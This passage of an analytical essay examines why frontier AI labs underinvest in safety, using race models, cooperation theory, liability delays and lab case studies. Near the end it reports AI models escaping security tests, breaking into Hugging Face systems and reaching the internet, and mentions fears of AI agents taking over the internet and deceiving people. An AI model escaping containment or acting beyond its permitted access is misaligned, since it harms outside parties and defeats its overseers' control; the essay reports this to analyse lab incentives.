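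Economists disagree about how adding labs affects the race. In Gan's model, more labs make the race faster, and the risk is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. In Polborn's (2025) model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and any further ones make everybody less reckless. In both models, going from one developer to two is dangerous, but that finding is of little use now that there are several.

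### How much impatience could explain

Gan concludes that discounting and the hazard externality cannot explain the speed of the race. That conclusion depends on the discount rate of 3% a year. The hazard externality is proportional to the discount rate, so greater impatience raises a lab's hurdle both directly and through the externality. The following recalculation, which is not in Gan's paper, keeps the hurdle at 8.3% a month and shows how much of it the contest has to supply at higher discount rates.

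| Yearly discount rate | Discounting | Hazard externality | Left for the contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 7.5 |
| 10% | 0.83 | 1.67 | 5.8 |
| 15% | 1.25 | 2.50 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 1.67 | 3.33 | 3.3 |
| 33% | 2.75 | 5.50 | 0 |

At 20% a year, discounting and the hazard externality account for 5.0 of the 8.3 points. At about 33%, they account for all of them, and the labs would race just as hard without a prize.

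Labs with higher discount rates also accept more risk. Without a contest, labs with a rate of 3% accept a 12% risk of catastrophe. At a rate of 20%, they would put 11% of their computing power into capability research and accept a 53% risk. Even a common rule would protect people less if impatient labs chose it. At a rate of 33%, the best rule for the labs would leave a 33% risk, compared with 6% at Gan's rate. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, greater patience makes pacing more attractive relative to racing.

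Impatience in Gan's model is a different problem from the horizon mismatch. The catastrophe comes within a few years and destroys the labs' own stakes, so nobody escapes the harm by leaving early. Impatience still matters because delay postpones the reward, and a short timeline does not remove this kind of impatience.

Whether 20% is realistic depends on who is investing. Venture capital investors commonly aim for 20% to 30% a year, and more from very young companies. These targets overstate their impatience because they allow for the many investments that fail, whereas Gan's model includes the risk of catastrophe separately. Actual returns are also usually lower. The 15% that Intuit required of its projects may be a better guide for an established company. At that rate, the contest still accounts for slightly more than half of the hurdle.

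Short tenure can have the same effect as a high discount rate. If an executive stays for seven years on average and loses their stake on leaving, the chance of leaving adds about 14 percentage points to their annual discount rate. This raises a 3% rate to about 17%, at which discounting and the hazard externality together account for just over half of the hurdle. An executive who keeps their shares after leaving discounts the future less.

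This impatience is not short-termism when managers seek a 15% return because the owners want one.

Gan's result weakens the case for impatience as the main cause of low safety spending, though impatience still matters. The discount rate has to be very high to explain low spending without the contest, at least if the labs believe that the risk is large. If the contest were as strong as Gan assumes and the labs also had a 20% discount rate, the hurdle would rise to 12.5%. The labs would then put all the computing power they could into capability research, and the risk would be 81%.

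### Why a nearer date leaves the hurdle unchanged

Suppose the takeoff period in Gan's model began in ten years instead of today. Each lab would discount its payoff for ten more years, but this would reduce the value of the prize, the business it keeps and the loss from a catastrophe in the same proportion, so its choice between speed and delay would stay the same. Moving the takeoff from 2036 to 2026 would therefore increase how much a lab cares about the catastrophe and about winning by the same proportion.

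The $2 billion safety programme became worthwhile when the harm moved from 20 years away to three because the lab paid for it in cash at once, so only the benefit moved closer. If safety work instead means losing ground in the race, that loss moves closer along with the benefit. Short timelines should therefore make labs more willing to pay for safety work that they can do alongside their other work, but no more willing to delay a model.

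Separately, a short takeoff makes racing worse in Gan's calculations. If competition stays equally strong, labs put 33% of their computing power into capability research when a full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months, 50% when it lasts 18 months, and 95%, the most the model allows, when it lasts 12 or nine months. A fast takeoff makes each month of exposure more dangerous, so slowing down reduces risk less.

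A head start may also become more valuable as AI improves. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes several advantages of being first, including data from early users and customers' switching costs. Another advantage is that a lab with a better model can use it to build the next one faster. This advantage would have been negligible when AI wrote little useful code, and it should be greatest just before transformative AI arrives. In Gan's terms, κ would rise as that date approached, and labs would lose more from a month's delay. If κ doubled, the labs would again go as fast as Gan's model allows.

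### Racing for a prize with negative expected value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Unlike Gan's labs, these companies can gain speed directly at the expense of safety. In the model, when more companies share the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed, and the risk of doom rises. Above a certain market size, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

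The economist Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it joins the AI race, so it may as well join and hope to win.

Suppose two companies are racing, and whichever wins has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs each of them $2 trillion. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gains $1 trillion. The winner therefore expects to lose $0.2 trillion (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2). But a company that drops out still faces the 40% risk of catastrophe and expects to lose $0.8 trillion, while one that stays in with an even chance of winning expects to lose $0.5 trillion.

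Dropping out would become the better choice if the remaining company slowed down enough to bring the risk below 25%, so the argument depends on how rivals respond. UChicago Harris reports that in this model a company that credibly commits to going slowly should cause its competitors to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. But in Gan's model, a small act of restraint makes rivals slow down only if the prize is large compared with the rest of their business, and makes them speed up if the prize is small.

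Racing could explain why people who fear AI continue to build it. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed a 2023 statement, which Tan quotes, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They may sincerely want rules for everyone while believing that stopping alone would achieve little. But the same behaviour would fit a leader who exaggerated the danger or thought their own lab was much safer than the others.

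### An experiment on falling behind

These models are all theoretical, and there is little direct evidence about how people behave in such a race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied this behaviour in 338 people recruited online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired participants and told each to act as a company developing a technology.

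In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately: 2.4 rather than 1 against a Safe opponent, and 2 rather than 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared them.

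A winner could still lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the pair. Over nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would expect about 59 points each. If both always chose Unsafe, they would expect about 61 points each with a 10% maximum, 27 with 60%, and 7 with 90%.

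Players often chose Unsafe even when the maximum was 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that people who liked risk would choose Unsafe more often. The results supported neither prediction.

In a further analysis that they had not planned in advance, Fernández Domingos and Han found that the opponent's behaviour mattered more. Players who had just chosen Safe had almost twice the odds of choosing Unsafe if their opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the effect of being ahead largely disappeared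 or reversed.

The experiment also had no version without a rival, and Unsafe paid more in every round, so some players might have chosen it without any race. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment could not show how people treat a shared catastrophe. Still, players took large risks even though they faced a possible loss within minutes and had no chance to leave first. The rival's last move predicted those risks better than the size of the possible loss did.

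### When competition makes products safer

Competition can also increase safety spending. Tsoy considers travel agencies that all use the same company's language model to answer customers. If an agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Better safety training lowers the agency's costs, which lets it take customers from its rivals.

The competing companies in this model invest more in safety than is best for the industry because part of each company's gain comes at the others' expense. With three companies, moderately similar products and errors that fall in proportion to the amount of training data, Tsoy's formulas imply that each company would aim to invest about 29% more in safety than is best for the industry.

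As in Gan's race, companies overspend on whatever wins business from their rivals, which is reliability for the agencies and speed for Gan's labs.

The company that supplies the language model may still underinvest, because it captures only part of the value of its safety work. A frontier lab is more like this supplier than like a travel agency, although many labs also sell chatbots directly to the public.

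Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that more training data can reduce. These are mostly frequent harms that companies already have a commercial reason to prevent. But the result makes total safety budgets hard to interpret, because a lab could double its spending to please business customers without doing any more to keep a powerful system under control.

Rivalry might even make companies wait. In Choi and colleagues' model, two companies decide whether to release AI now or test it first. If their systems have similar flaws, each can learn from the other's mistakes, so both may wait for the other to release first. But if being first brings a large advantage, they may release too early, and sometimes each does so only because it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues assume that a company can withdraw an unsafe system after one period and prevent any further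 harm, so their model fits a faulty product much better than an AI system that escapes human control.

### Whether short timelines bring more money into the race

Some people worry that predicting transformative AI soon will attract investors who care about the prize and not the danger. The horizon weight gives this worry some support. It applies to gains as well as losses, so an earlier date makes racing more attractive as well as prevention. At the 3% discount rate and seven-year average stay used earlier, a $1 trillion prize is worth about $30 billion today if it is 20 years away and about $600 billion if it is three years away.

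Showing that forecasts have had this effect is harder. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that improvements in AI raise investment in AI companies. But the same improvements lead forecasters to expect transformative AI sooner, so investment would rise as timelines shortened even if no investor read a forecast. Someone who becomes convinced that AI will soon transform the world may also become both more eager to invest and more worried about AI.

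Extra money that funds a new competitor raises the risk in both Gan's model and that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. In the second model, giving extra money to existing companies always makes them reach AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk. UChicago Harris reports that extra resources may improve safety when there are few competitors, because each can afford to spend more on both safety and speed.

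Investors' beliefs about the prize may matter more than the amount they invest. If Gan's prize were 25% of the industry's total value instead of 50%, the labs would put only 8% of their computing power into capability research, and the risk would fall from 75% to 49%. If the prize were 75% of the total value, the labs would go as fast as the model allows, and the risk would rise to 81%. A short timeline is therefore more dangerous if it leads people to expect that the winner will take nearly everything than if it leads them to expect several successful companies.

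Governments may also have their own incentive to race. Rendall and colleagues describe a growing belief in the United States that it is racing China, and that the first country to build AGI could dominate the world. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to develop AGI. Rendall and colleagues argue that China did not yet appear intent on such a race, and that American efforts to win could provoke one.

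## How a shorter future weakens cooperation, liability and slow research

If catastrophe is closer, it counts for more in a lab's decisions, but slow safeguards have less time to work. Rivals have less future cooperation to lose by cheating, a court may rule too late to matter, and research may finish after the danger has arrived.

### Why cooperation needs a future

Suppose two labs agree to develop AI slowly, and each decides once a year whether to keep to the agreement. A lab earns 3 if both keep to the agreement, 1 if both race, 5 if it races alone and 0 if only its rival races. In any year, a lab earns more by racing, whatever the other does, but both earn more if neither races than if both do. Game theorists call this a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

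The agreement can survive if each lab threatens to race forever once the other has cheated. Let δ be the weight a lab gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. Cooperating forever is worth 3 / (1 − δ). Cheating is worth 5 this year and 1 in every later year, or 5 + δ / (1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

The weight depends on the lab's patience and on the chance that the race will still be going next year. If the race lasts *n* years on average and the yearly discount rate is *r*, the weight is δ = (1 − 1/*n*) / (1 + *r*). At a 3% discount rate, it is 0.91 for a race that lasts 15 years on average and 0.49 for one that lasts two. Equally patient labs could keep the agreement in the first case but not in the second.

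In theory, a known end date makes cooperation harder to sustain. Neither lab can be punished later for racing in the final year, so both race. They then have nothing to lose by racing the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that real people cooperate about as much in long games of known length as in games of unknown length, except in the last few rounds. If labs behave the same way, cooperation would be most at risk when both think the end is close.

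Experiments support the basic prediction. Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the shadow of the future*, found that people playing games that ended at random cooperated more when the game was more likely to continue. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, combined data from many such experiments and found that cooperation was more common where players can in theory sustain it, but even there, most people did not necessarily cooperate. One reason may be that players doubt the other will cooperate. A lab that thinks its rival is as likely to race from the start as to honour the agreement needs a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.5.

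Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, studied how the length of a race affects safety. In their model, developers who ignore safety move 1.5 times as fast as those who act safely, but may suffer a disaster that wipes out their gains. Winning is worth 10,000, and each step is worth 4. In a race of 100 steps, the prize averages 100 per step, so speed matters most. Over a million steps the average falls to 0.01, and developers who act safely tend to do better.

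In the short race, reckless developers come to dominate unless their chance of disaster exceeds about 78%, even though everyone would be better off acting safely once that chance exceeds 33%. Adding developers who start safely and then copy their rival's last move does not change these thresholds, presumably because retaliation achieves little against a rival who is about to win. In the model, developers imitate whoever is doing well, which is a crude description of how a lab's board makes decisions.

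### Faster monitoring

Labs can respond to cheating in less than a year. If they checked on each other every month, a two-year race would contain 24 moves on average, and the weight would be (1 − 1/24) / 1.03^(1/12), or about 0.96. Even checking twice a year instead of once would raise the weight to 0.74. A short timeline therefore rules out cooperation only if the labs are slow to notice what their rivals are doing.

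This reply assumes that a month's head start is worth no more, relative to a month of cooperation, than a year's head start was relative to a year of cooperation. If racing alone for a month paid 50 instead of 5, the labs would need a weight of 0.959, slightly more than monthly checks would provide. A payoff that large is most plausible shortly before transformative AI, when competition is most intense.

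Monitoring may also have to speed up as AI improves. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one of which is six months behind. At the start, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. It gets about four-fifths of its initial progress by copying the leader, and copying yields less as the gap closes. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so after two years the follower could catch up in 5.7 months.

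In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 from cooperating, 3.2 from a successful secret advance and 1.0 from an open race. A 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to deter cheating, because a country that cheats would then expect 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no more than it gets from cooperating. As the time to respond shrinks, inspectors must work harder to keep that chance at 32%. After about 19 months, inspection costs more than either country gains from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring would move that point to about 32 months.

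This example assumes specific payoffs and assumes that a temporary lead is decisive. If the follower cheated from the beginning of a three-year pause and nobody responded, it would overtake the leader. But the leader would restart on schedule and still be the first to build AI that outperforms top human experts in every field.

The labs' leaders have described the problem similarly. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed but said an enforceable deal would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms in this position. Each can stop for good, and the risk of disaster ends once both have stopped. If the firms are evenly matched, each wants to continue as long as a little more progress would raise its profits by a larger percentage than the chance of disaster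 it adds. If another year of progress would raise profits by 30%, they would continue until the risk of disaster was about 30% a year.

When each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, neither goes past that point. But if firms find out slowly enough, one that stopped first would watch its rival pull ahead for months while the danger continued, so they can also end up racing forever, which eventually makes disaster certain.

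Faster monitoring, however, can sometimes keep firms racing. If each firm thinks its rival may be a fanatic who will never stop, but expects to learn quickly if the rival does stop, it can wait for proof before stopping itself. If both firms wait, both keep racing. Fudenberg and Koh find that at middling levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can destroy an agreement to stop immediately, while much faster detection can restore it. When trust is low enough, both firms race until disaster.

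### How danger can restrain labs without regulation

In the simple dilemma, the labs' choices don't affect when the race ends. But racing makes a catastrophe more likely, so restraint lengthens the future. In the two-year race with yearly moves, the weight of 0.49 was slightly too low for cooperation. The labs could cooperate if racing also carried a chance of more than about 7% a year of ending all profits. But if racing alone paid 6 instead of 5, no chance of catastrophe, however high, would be enough, because cooperating until the race ended would be worth only 5.8 in total.

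*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the later model by Fudenberg and Koh, includes this feedback. At every moment, each of two firms chooses a speed from zero (pausing) to one (racing). A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g*, where *g* is between zero and one. The firms face a hazard only once at least one of them goes above the threshold. Both are then exposed to it, and it may increase with the distance above the threshold. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

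If both firms stay level on the threshold, their profits grow at *g*(α − β). If both race, profits grow at α − β until disaster strikes. The outcome depends on the hazard:

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing, because racing pays more even when both do it.
- Between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, the firms may either pace or race, depending on what each expects of the other.
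- Above (1 − *g*)α, racing at all times is no longer stable, because a firm in the lead gains by slowing down even if its rival keeps racing.

For example, suppose α is 20% a year, β is 15%, the discount rate is 10%, and safety advances half as fast as a racing firm. Suppose also that the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. Racing together then adds 2.5 percentage points a year to each firm's profit growth, so they will not slow down if the hazard is below 2.5%. A leader that slows alone gives up 10 points of growth until its rival draws level. It would be willing to slow alone if the hazard were above 10% a year.

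A large enough danger can restrain these firms without any regulator, even though they care only about their own profits. This is the most hopeful result for someone with a short timeline, provided that the labs believe the danger is high. In this example, a lab that estimates the hazard at 2% a year will race, even if outsiders would bear most of the damage.

Patience helps firms pace when the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, because the worst dangers of a race then come later. With the same growth rates and a 10% discount rate, pacing becomes possible if each year of full-speed progress beyond the threshold adds about half a percentage point to the hazard. At a 20% discount rate, each year must add about one point. If the hazard is constant, the discount rate doesn't affect whether the firms can pace.

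A late start can lead even firms that fear disaster to race. Models already above the threshold stay dangerous during a pause, so the firms bear both the risk and the lost growth until safety catches up. In the example, with a constant hazard of 5% a year, two evenly matched firms would prefer pausing to racing only if safety could catch up within about 4.6 years. If AI progress has been so fast that safety needs longer, they would race.

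Hidden models make restraint harder too. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that can see each other's products but not the models under development. A firm that breaks the agreement can build a lead before its rival finds out. In their example, at a hazard of 5%, the firms can still pace if models become public within about 4.7 years. At 3%, when the gains from pacing are small, models must become public within about 11 months. Above 10%, the firms can pace however long the delay.

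The delay may matter more than these figures suggest, because this version of the model assumes that a hidden system earns no profits and creates no danger until its release. A real lab can use an unreleased system to speed up its own research, and that system could cause harm inside the lab. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs could shorten the delay.

### Courts may rule too late

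Lawsuits also deter labs through the prospect of a future loss. Limited liability caps what a lab can lose, and slow courts reduce the present value of even that loss. The table shows how long some well-known cases took.

| Case | Start | Main settlement or final ruling | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Exxon Valdez* oil spill | March 1989 | June 2008 | 19 years |
| *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill | April 2010 | October 2015 | 5½ years |
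| Bhopal gas leak | December 1984 | February 1989 | 4 years |
| Merck's painkiller Vioxx | September 2004 (withdrawal) | November 2007 | 3 years |
| Authors' claim against Anthropic over pirated books | August 2024 (lawsuit) | September 2025 | 1 year |
| Volkswagen's emissions cheating | September 2015 (exposure) | June 2016 | 9 months |

If an AI system caused a disaster in early 2027 and the case took as long as *Deepwater Horizon*, the lab would settle in mid-2032, roughly three years after Hassabis expects AGI. The quick cases were unusual because Volkswagen admitted what it had done, and American copyright law sets a range of damages for each work, which helped Anthropic estimate how much it could lose. A lab accused of causing a disaster would probably dispute both the facts and the law.

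Ordinary discounting would weaken the threat only slightly. At 3% a year, a $10 billion payment due in five and a half years is worth $8.5 billion today. The bigger problem is that by then the lab may have won the race and find $10 billion trivial, or may have lost and have no money left to pay. A lab that sees a 50% chance that one of these will happen will treat the threat as half as large.

Investors can react much faster than courts. BP lost about half its market value within two months of the *Deepwater Horizon* explosion, and in June 2010 it agreed to set aside $20 billion for claims. A lab that is publicly traded or needs to raise money could suffer the same kind of loss immediately. But a future judgment will lower share prices only if investors think it will still matter when it comes. Courts can also order a company to stop doing something long before they decide on damages.

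Reputation works partly like the repeated game. Suppose customers were certain to find out if a lab skimped on safety, and their distrust would cost it $20 billion a year for as long as the race lasted. At a 3% discount rate, the lab would lose about $207 billion if the race lasted 15 years on average, but only about $38 billion if it lasted two. Skimping to save $50 billion would therefore be profitable only in the shorter race.

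But a lab close to transformative AI also depends heavily on investors, governments and its own staff, who can withdraw their support within weeks. A scandal at that moment might make it lose the race. Short timelines therefore weaken a lab's incentive to avoid an immediate scandal less than its incentive to build trust that brings benefits over decades.

### Research that takes longer than the timeline

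Some safety work, such as testing a finished model, can help within months. Other work, such as developing a mathematical theory of how AI systems form and pursue goals, takes years. To compare how a nearer date affects each kind, suppose the $1 trillion company from earlier is considering a project that would lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. The example uses the same long and short timelines as before, with harm in three, 10 or 30 years, and a 3% discount rate. A project that takes five years would not reduce the risk if the harm came in three years.

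| | Long timeline | Short timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate project, value to owners | $1.2 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Five-year project, value to owners | $0.7 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Immediate project, value to everyone | $574 billion | $829 billion |
| Five-year project, value to everyone | $483 billion | $189 billion |

A shorter timeline makes the immediate project almost four times as valuable to the owners and nearly halves the value of the slow one. The slow project also loses value for society, so a lab that moves money from slow to quick research is not necessarily being short-sighted. But the slow project would still be worth $189 billion to society, and so well worth funding, while the owners would pay no more than $0.4 billion for it.

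Vladimir Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that a slow project can be useful even if people cannot finish it in time, because AI systems could take it over. People can direct those systems better if they already understand the subject, so even a very incomplete theory would give the systems something to develop. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment about what to study. Nesov thinks this applies especially to agent foundations, the theoretical study of goals and decision-making, which people alone might take decades to turn into practical methods.

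Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, co-author of *The AI Risk Spectrum*, replied that short timelines probably make such research about 10 times less useful. Theory takes time away from work on current systems or policy. A mistaken theory could also mislead the AI researchers, and people who enjoy theoretical work have a motive to believe it will remain useful. David Manheim sided with Nesov, partly because superintelligence might still be far off even if a rough form of AGI arrives soon.

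A calculation shows how both sides could be right. Suppose a project needs 10 years of human work, and AI researchers who work 10 times as fast will arrive in three years. They would finish the remaining seven years' worth of work in about eight months. Each year of human effort beforehand saves them only about five weeks, which fits Segerie's estimate. But if the danger came six months after the AI researchers did, the early work would decide whether the project finished in time, because people would need to have completed five years' worth of work before the AI researchers arrived.

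The argument has become more plausible since April 2025, at least for mathematical theory, because AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. But a computer can check a proof much more easily than anyone can check whether a theory addresses the right danger. Some research consists mainly of waiting, such as following how people's use of AI changes over several years, and working faster doesn't shorten the wait.

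Commenters on *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* also asked who would instruct the AI researchers. One argued that lab leaders would decide, so unpopular lines of research might get no computing power. Another replied that outsiders could use the same models as long as at least one leading lab kept selling access. Labs might stop selling it if the models became too dangerous or too valuable to share. Another objection was that the AI systems might be untrustworthy, a serious problem if their research is meant to establish whether people can trust them.

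If AI systems will soon do research cheaply, a lab also has a reason to postpone it. One commenter recommended putting off engineering-heavy projects until AI makes engineering cheap. That is sensible advice for a single project, but a lab that followed it generally could spend very little on slow research today, sincerely intending to do it later, and then find that it had no time or that it needed the computing power for the race.

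### When effort has the most effect

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note from the organisation Forethought, examines how much good people trying to improve the long-term future could do if AI research became fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It sets aside how likely each date is.

Work to prevent AI from taking over probably has the most effect if automation is two to 10 years away. Researchers who can start immediately have the most influence at the shorter end, when the risk is higher and fewer people are working on the problem. Donors have more influence at the longer end, because they need time to find and train people. The community that funds much of this work has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At that rate, its resources would multiply two to six times over eight years.

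Other work, such as preventing a small group from seizing power with AI, probably has the most effect if automation is more than 10 years away. Forethought's examples of slow strategies include teaching students about AI safety, supporting politicians early in their careers and helping to build a safety research community in China. If timelines are short, it favours detailed plans that use existing techniques.

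Two Forethought researchers also estimated how good the future would be if humanity avoided a takeover, and both gave the highest value to the 2035 scenario. By their figures, lowering the risk of takeover by one percentage point in that scenario is worth as much as lowering it by 1.3 or 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. They stress that many of the inputs are guesses and that they might have reached a different answer on another day.

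Labs face the same difficulty in spending money quickly, although Forethought does not study profit-seeking companies. In the earlier example, where each $1 billion removed just under a tenth of the remaining avoidable risk, owners who expected harm in three years would spend about $11 billion and remove two-thirds of that risk. If a shortage of time and trained researchers made each dollar half as effective, they would spend about $8 billion and remove only a third. If each dollar were less than a third as effective, they would spend nothing.

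## What the labs did as the expected date came nearer

If horizon mismatch were the main cause of low safety effort, each lab should have done more safety work as transformative AI approached, even without an agreement or an accident to prompt it. With the 3% discount rate and seven-year average stay used earlier, a harm expected in 2029 had a horizon weight of 0.35 in 2023 and 0.60 in 2026, so the same safety programme would have become about two-thirds more valuable to the owners because three years had passed.

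If racing were the main cause of underinvestment in safety, we would expect lab leaders to ask for limits on every company, while avoiding delays and dropping promises that apply only to their own. They could still spend more on safety work that doesn't slow them down.

If labs neglect safety mainly because outsiders bear the losses, they should put more effort into it when something makes them bear more of those losses, such as a publicised incident, a lawsuit or a new law. How close the expected date is should make little difference.

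### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team, led by its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI said such AI could arrive before 2030. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured as of July 2023, spread over the four years.

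This was a share of OpenAI's total computing power in 2023, so it would become a smaller fraction of the total as the company grew. If the total doubled every year, the same amount would be 2.5% of it by mid-2026.

Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never delivered the 20%. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI earlier that year, told *Fortune* that the number of OpenAI staff working on the long-term risks of AGI had fallen from about 30 to about 16.

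Forecasters were moving their dates closer during this period, so under the horizon mismatch argument, safety effort should have risen rather than fallen. But the episode has other possible explanations. Sutskever had taken part in the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, which probably hurt the team's standing. Leike also went to Anthropic, so some of the safety effort OpenAI lost moved to a rival.

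### Anthropic drops a promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pausing training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards to handle. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a version that no longer makes this promise unconditionally. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the industry should do. It also commits Anthropic to publishing safety goals and regular reports on risk.

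Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic also said that the results of tests for dangerous abilities had been less clear than it had hoped, and that governments had been slow to act.

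A month earlier, Dario Amodei had written that powerful AI might be one or two years away. So a lab with one of the shortest timelines in the industry weakened its most expensive promise when, according to the horizon mismatch argument, it should have been strengthening it. The lab's stated reason is what one would expect in a race. But a company has an interest in blaming its rivals for a decision that saves it money, so its explanation is weaker evidence than the decision itself.

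### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from an internal security test and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face. According to Axios, OpenAI announced on 18 August a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. The timing suggests that the July incident was at least part of the reason.

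The second pause has a clearer cause. On 20 September a research model escaped a restricted training environment and reached the internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links this incident to OpenAI's decision to stop training its most capable models. The pause also covered evaluations and lasted until 1 October. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, reports that automated monitors raised the alarm within 15 minutes and that OpenAI considered the incident less serious than the July one. OpenAI decided not to restart the training run involved and said it might pause again.

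OpenAI then changed how it trains models. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now has no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, says developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

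The two pauses together lasted about 25 days, though the first covered only part of OpenAI's training. OpenAI paused both times without a promise from its rivals to wait, which is more restraint than we would expect if labs were simply racing each other. The pauses fit the idea that labs respond when harm to outsiders becomes public.

But a lab also learns from an incident that its models are more dangerous than it thought, and even owners who expected to bear every loss themselves would respond to that. Anthropic's conduct that summer suggests that this learning matters as well as publicity. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 security test runs in July and August and found three escapes of its own. The companies affected had not noticed until Anthropic told them. Anthropic then moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability and paused nonessential training.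 A lab that cared only about publicity would have had less reason to look for incidents that nobody else had noticed, although it might have feared that somebody would find them later.

### Amodei's September essay

On 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for the whole industry to slow down. Amodei gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face incident had also convinced him that a group of AI agents with the same faults but greater abilities could do catastrophic damage. He feared that in six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet.

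In June, before the incident, he had already called for the government to have power to block dangerous AI (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026), so the incident cannot be the only reason he wanted limits.

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant extent. Researchers would have had little to study. They can learn much more from current models about what can go wrong, so an extra year is now worth more. Amodei gives this as the reason for the timing, though the essay could also be taken as a sign that horizon mismatch was fading, because a danger six to 12 months away is inside almost every decision horizon at a frontier lab.

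In terms of the private return formula, Amodei is saying that Δ*p*, the reduction in risk from safety work, has grown. Even a perfectly patient lab would have saved some of its effort for when it would achieve most, so a rise in safety effort shortly before transformative AI would not prove that impatience had held earlier effort down.

The essay proposes three steps, and Anthropic committed to only the first by itself:

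- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts get lasting, employee-like access to a lab, check whether it keeps its safety promises and report incidents. Anthropic promised this unconditionally and asked governments to require it of others.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Amodei wrote that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
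- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Evaluators do not necessarily slow a lab down. The steps that would do so all required someone else to act, as we would expect if labs were racing.

### The replies

Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He also said the company did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law to address safety. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company.

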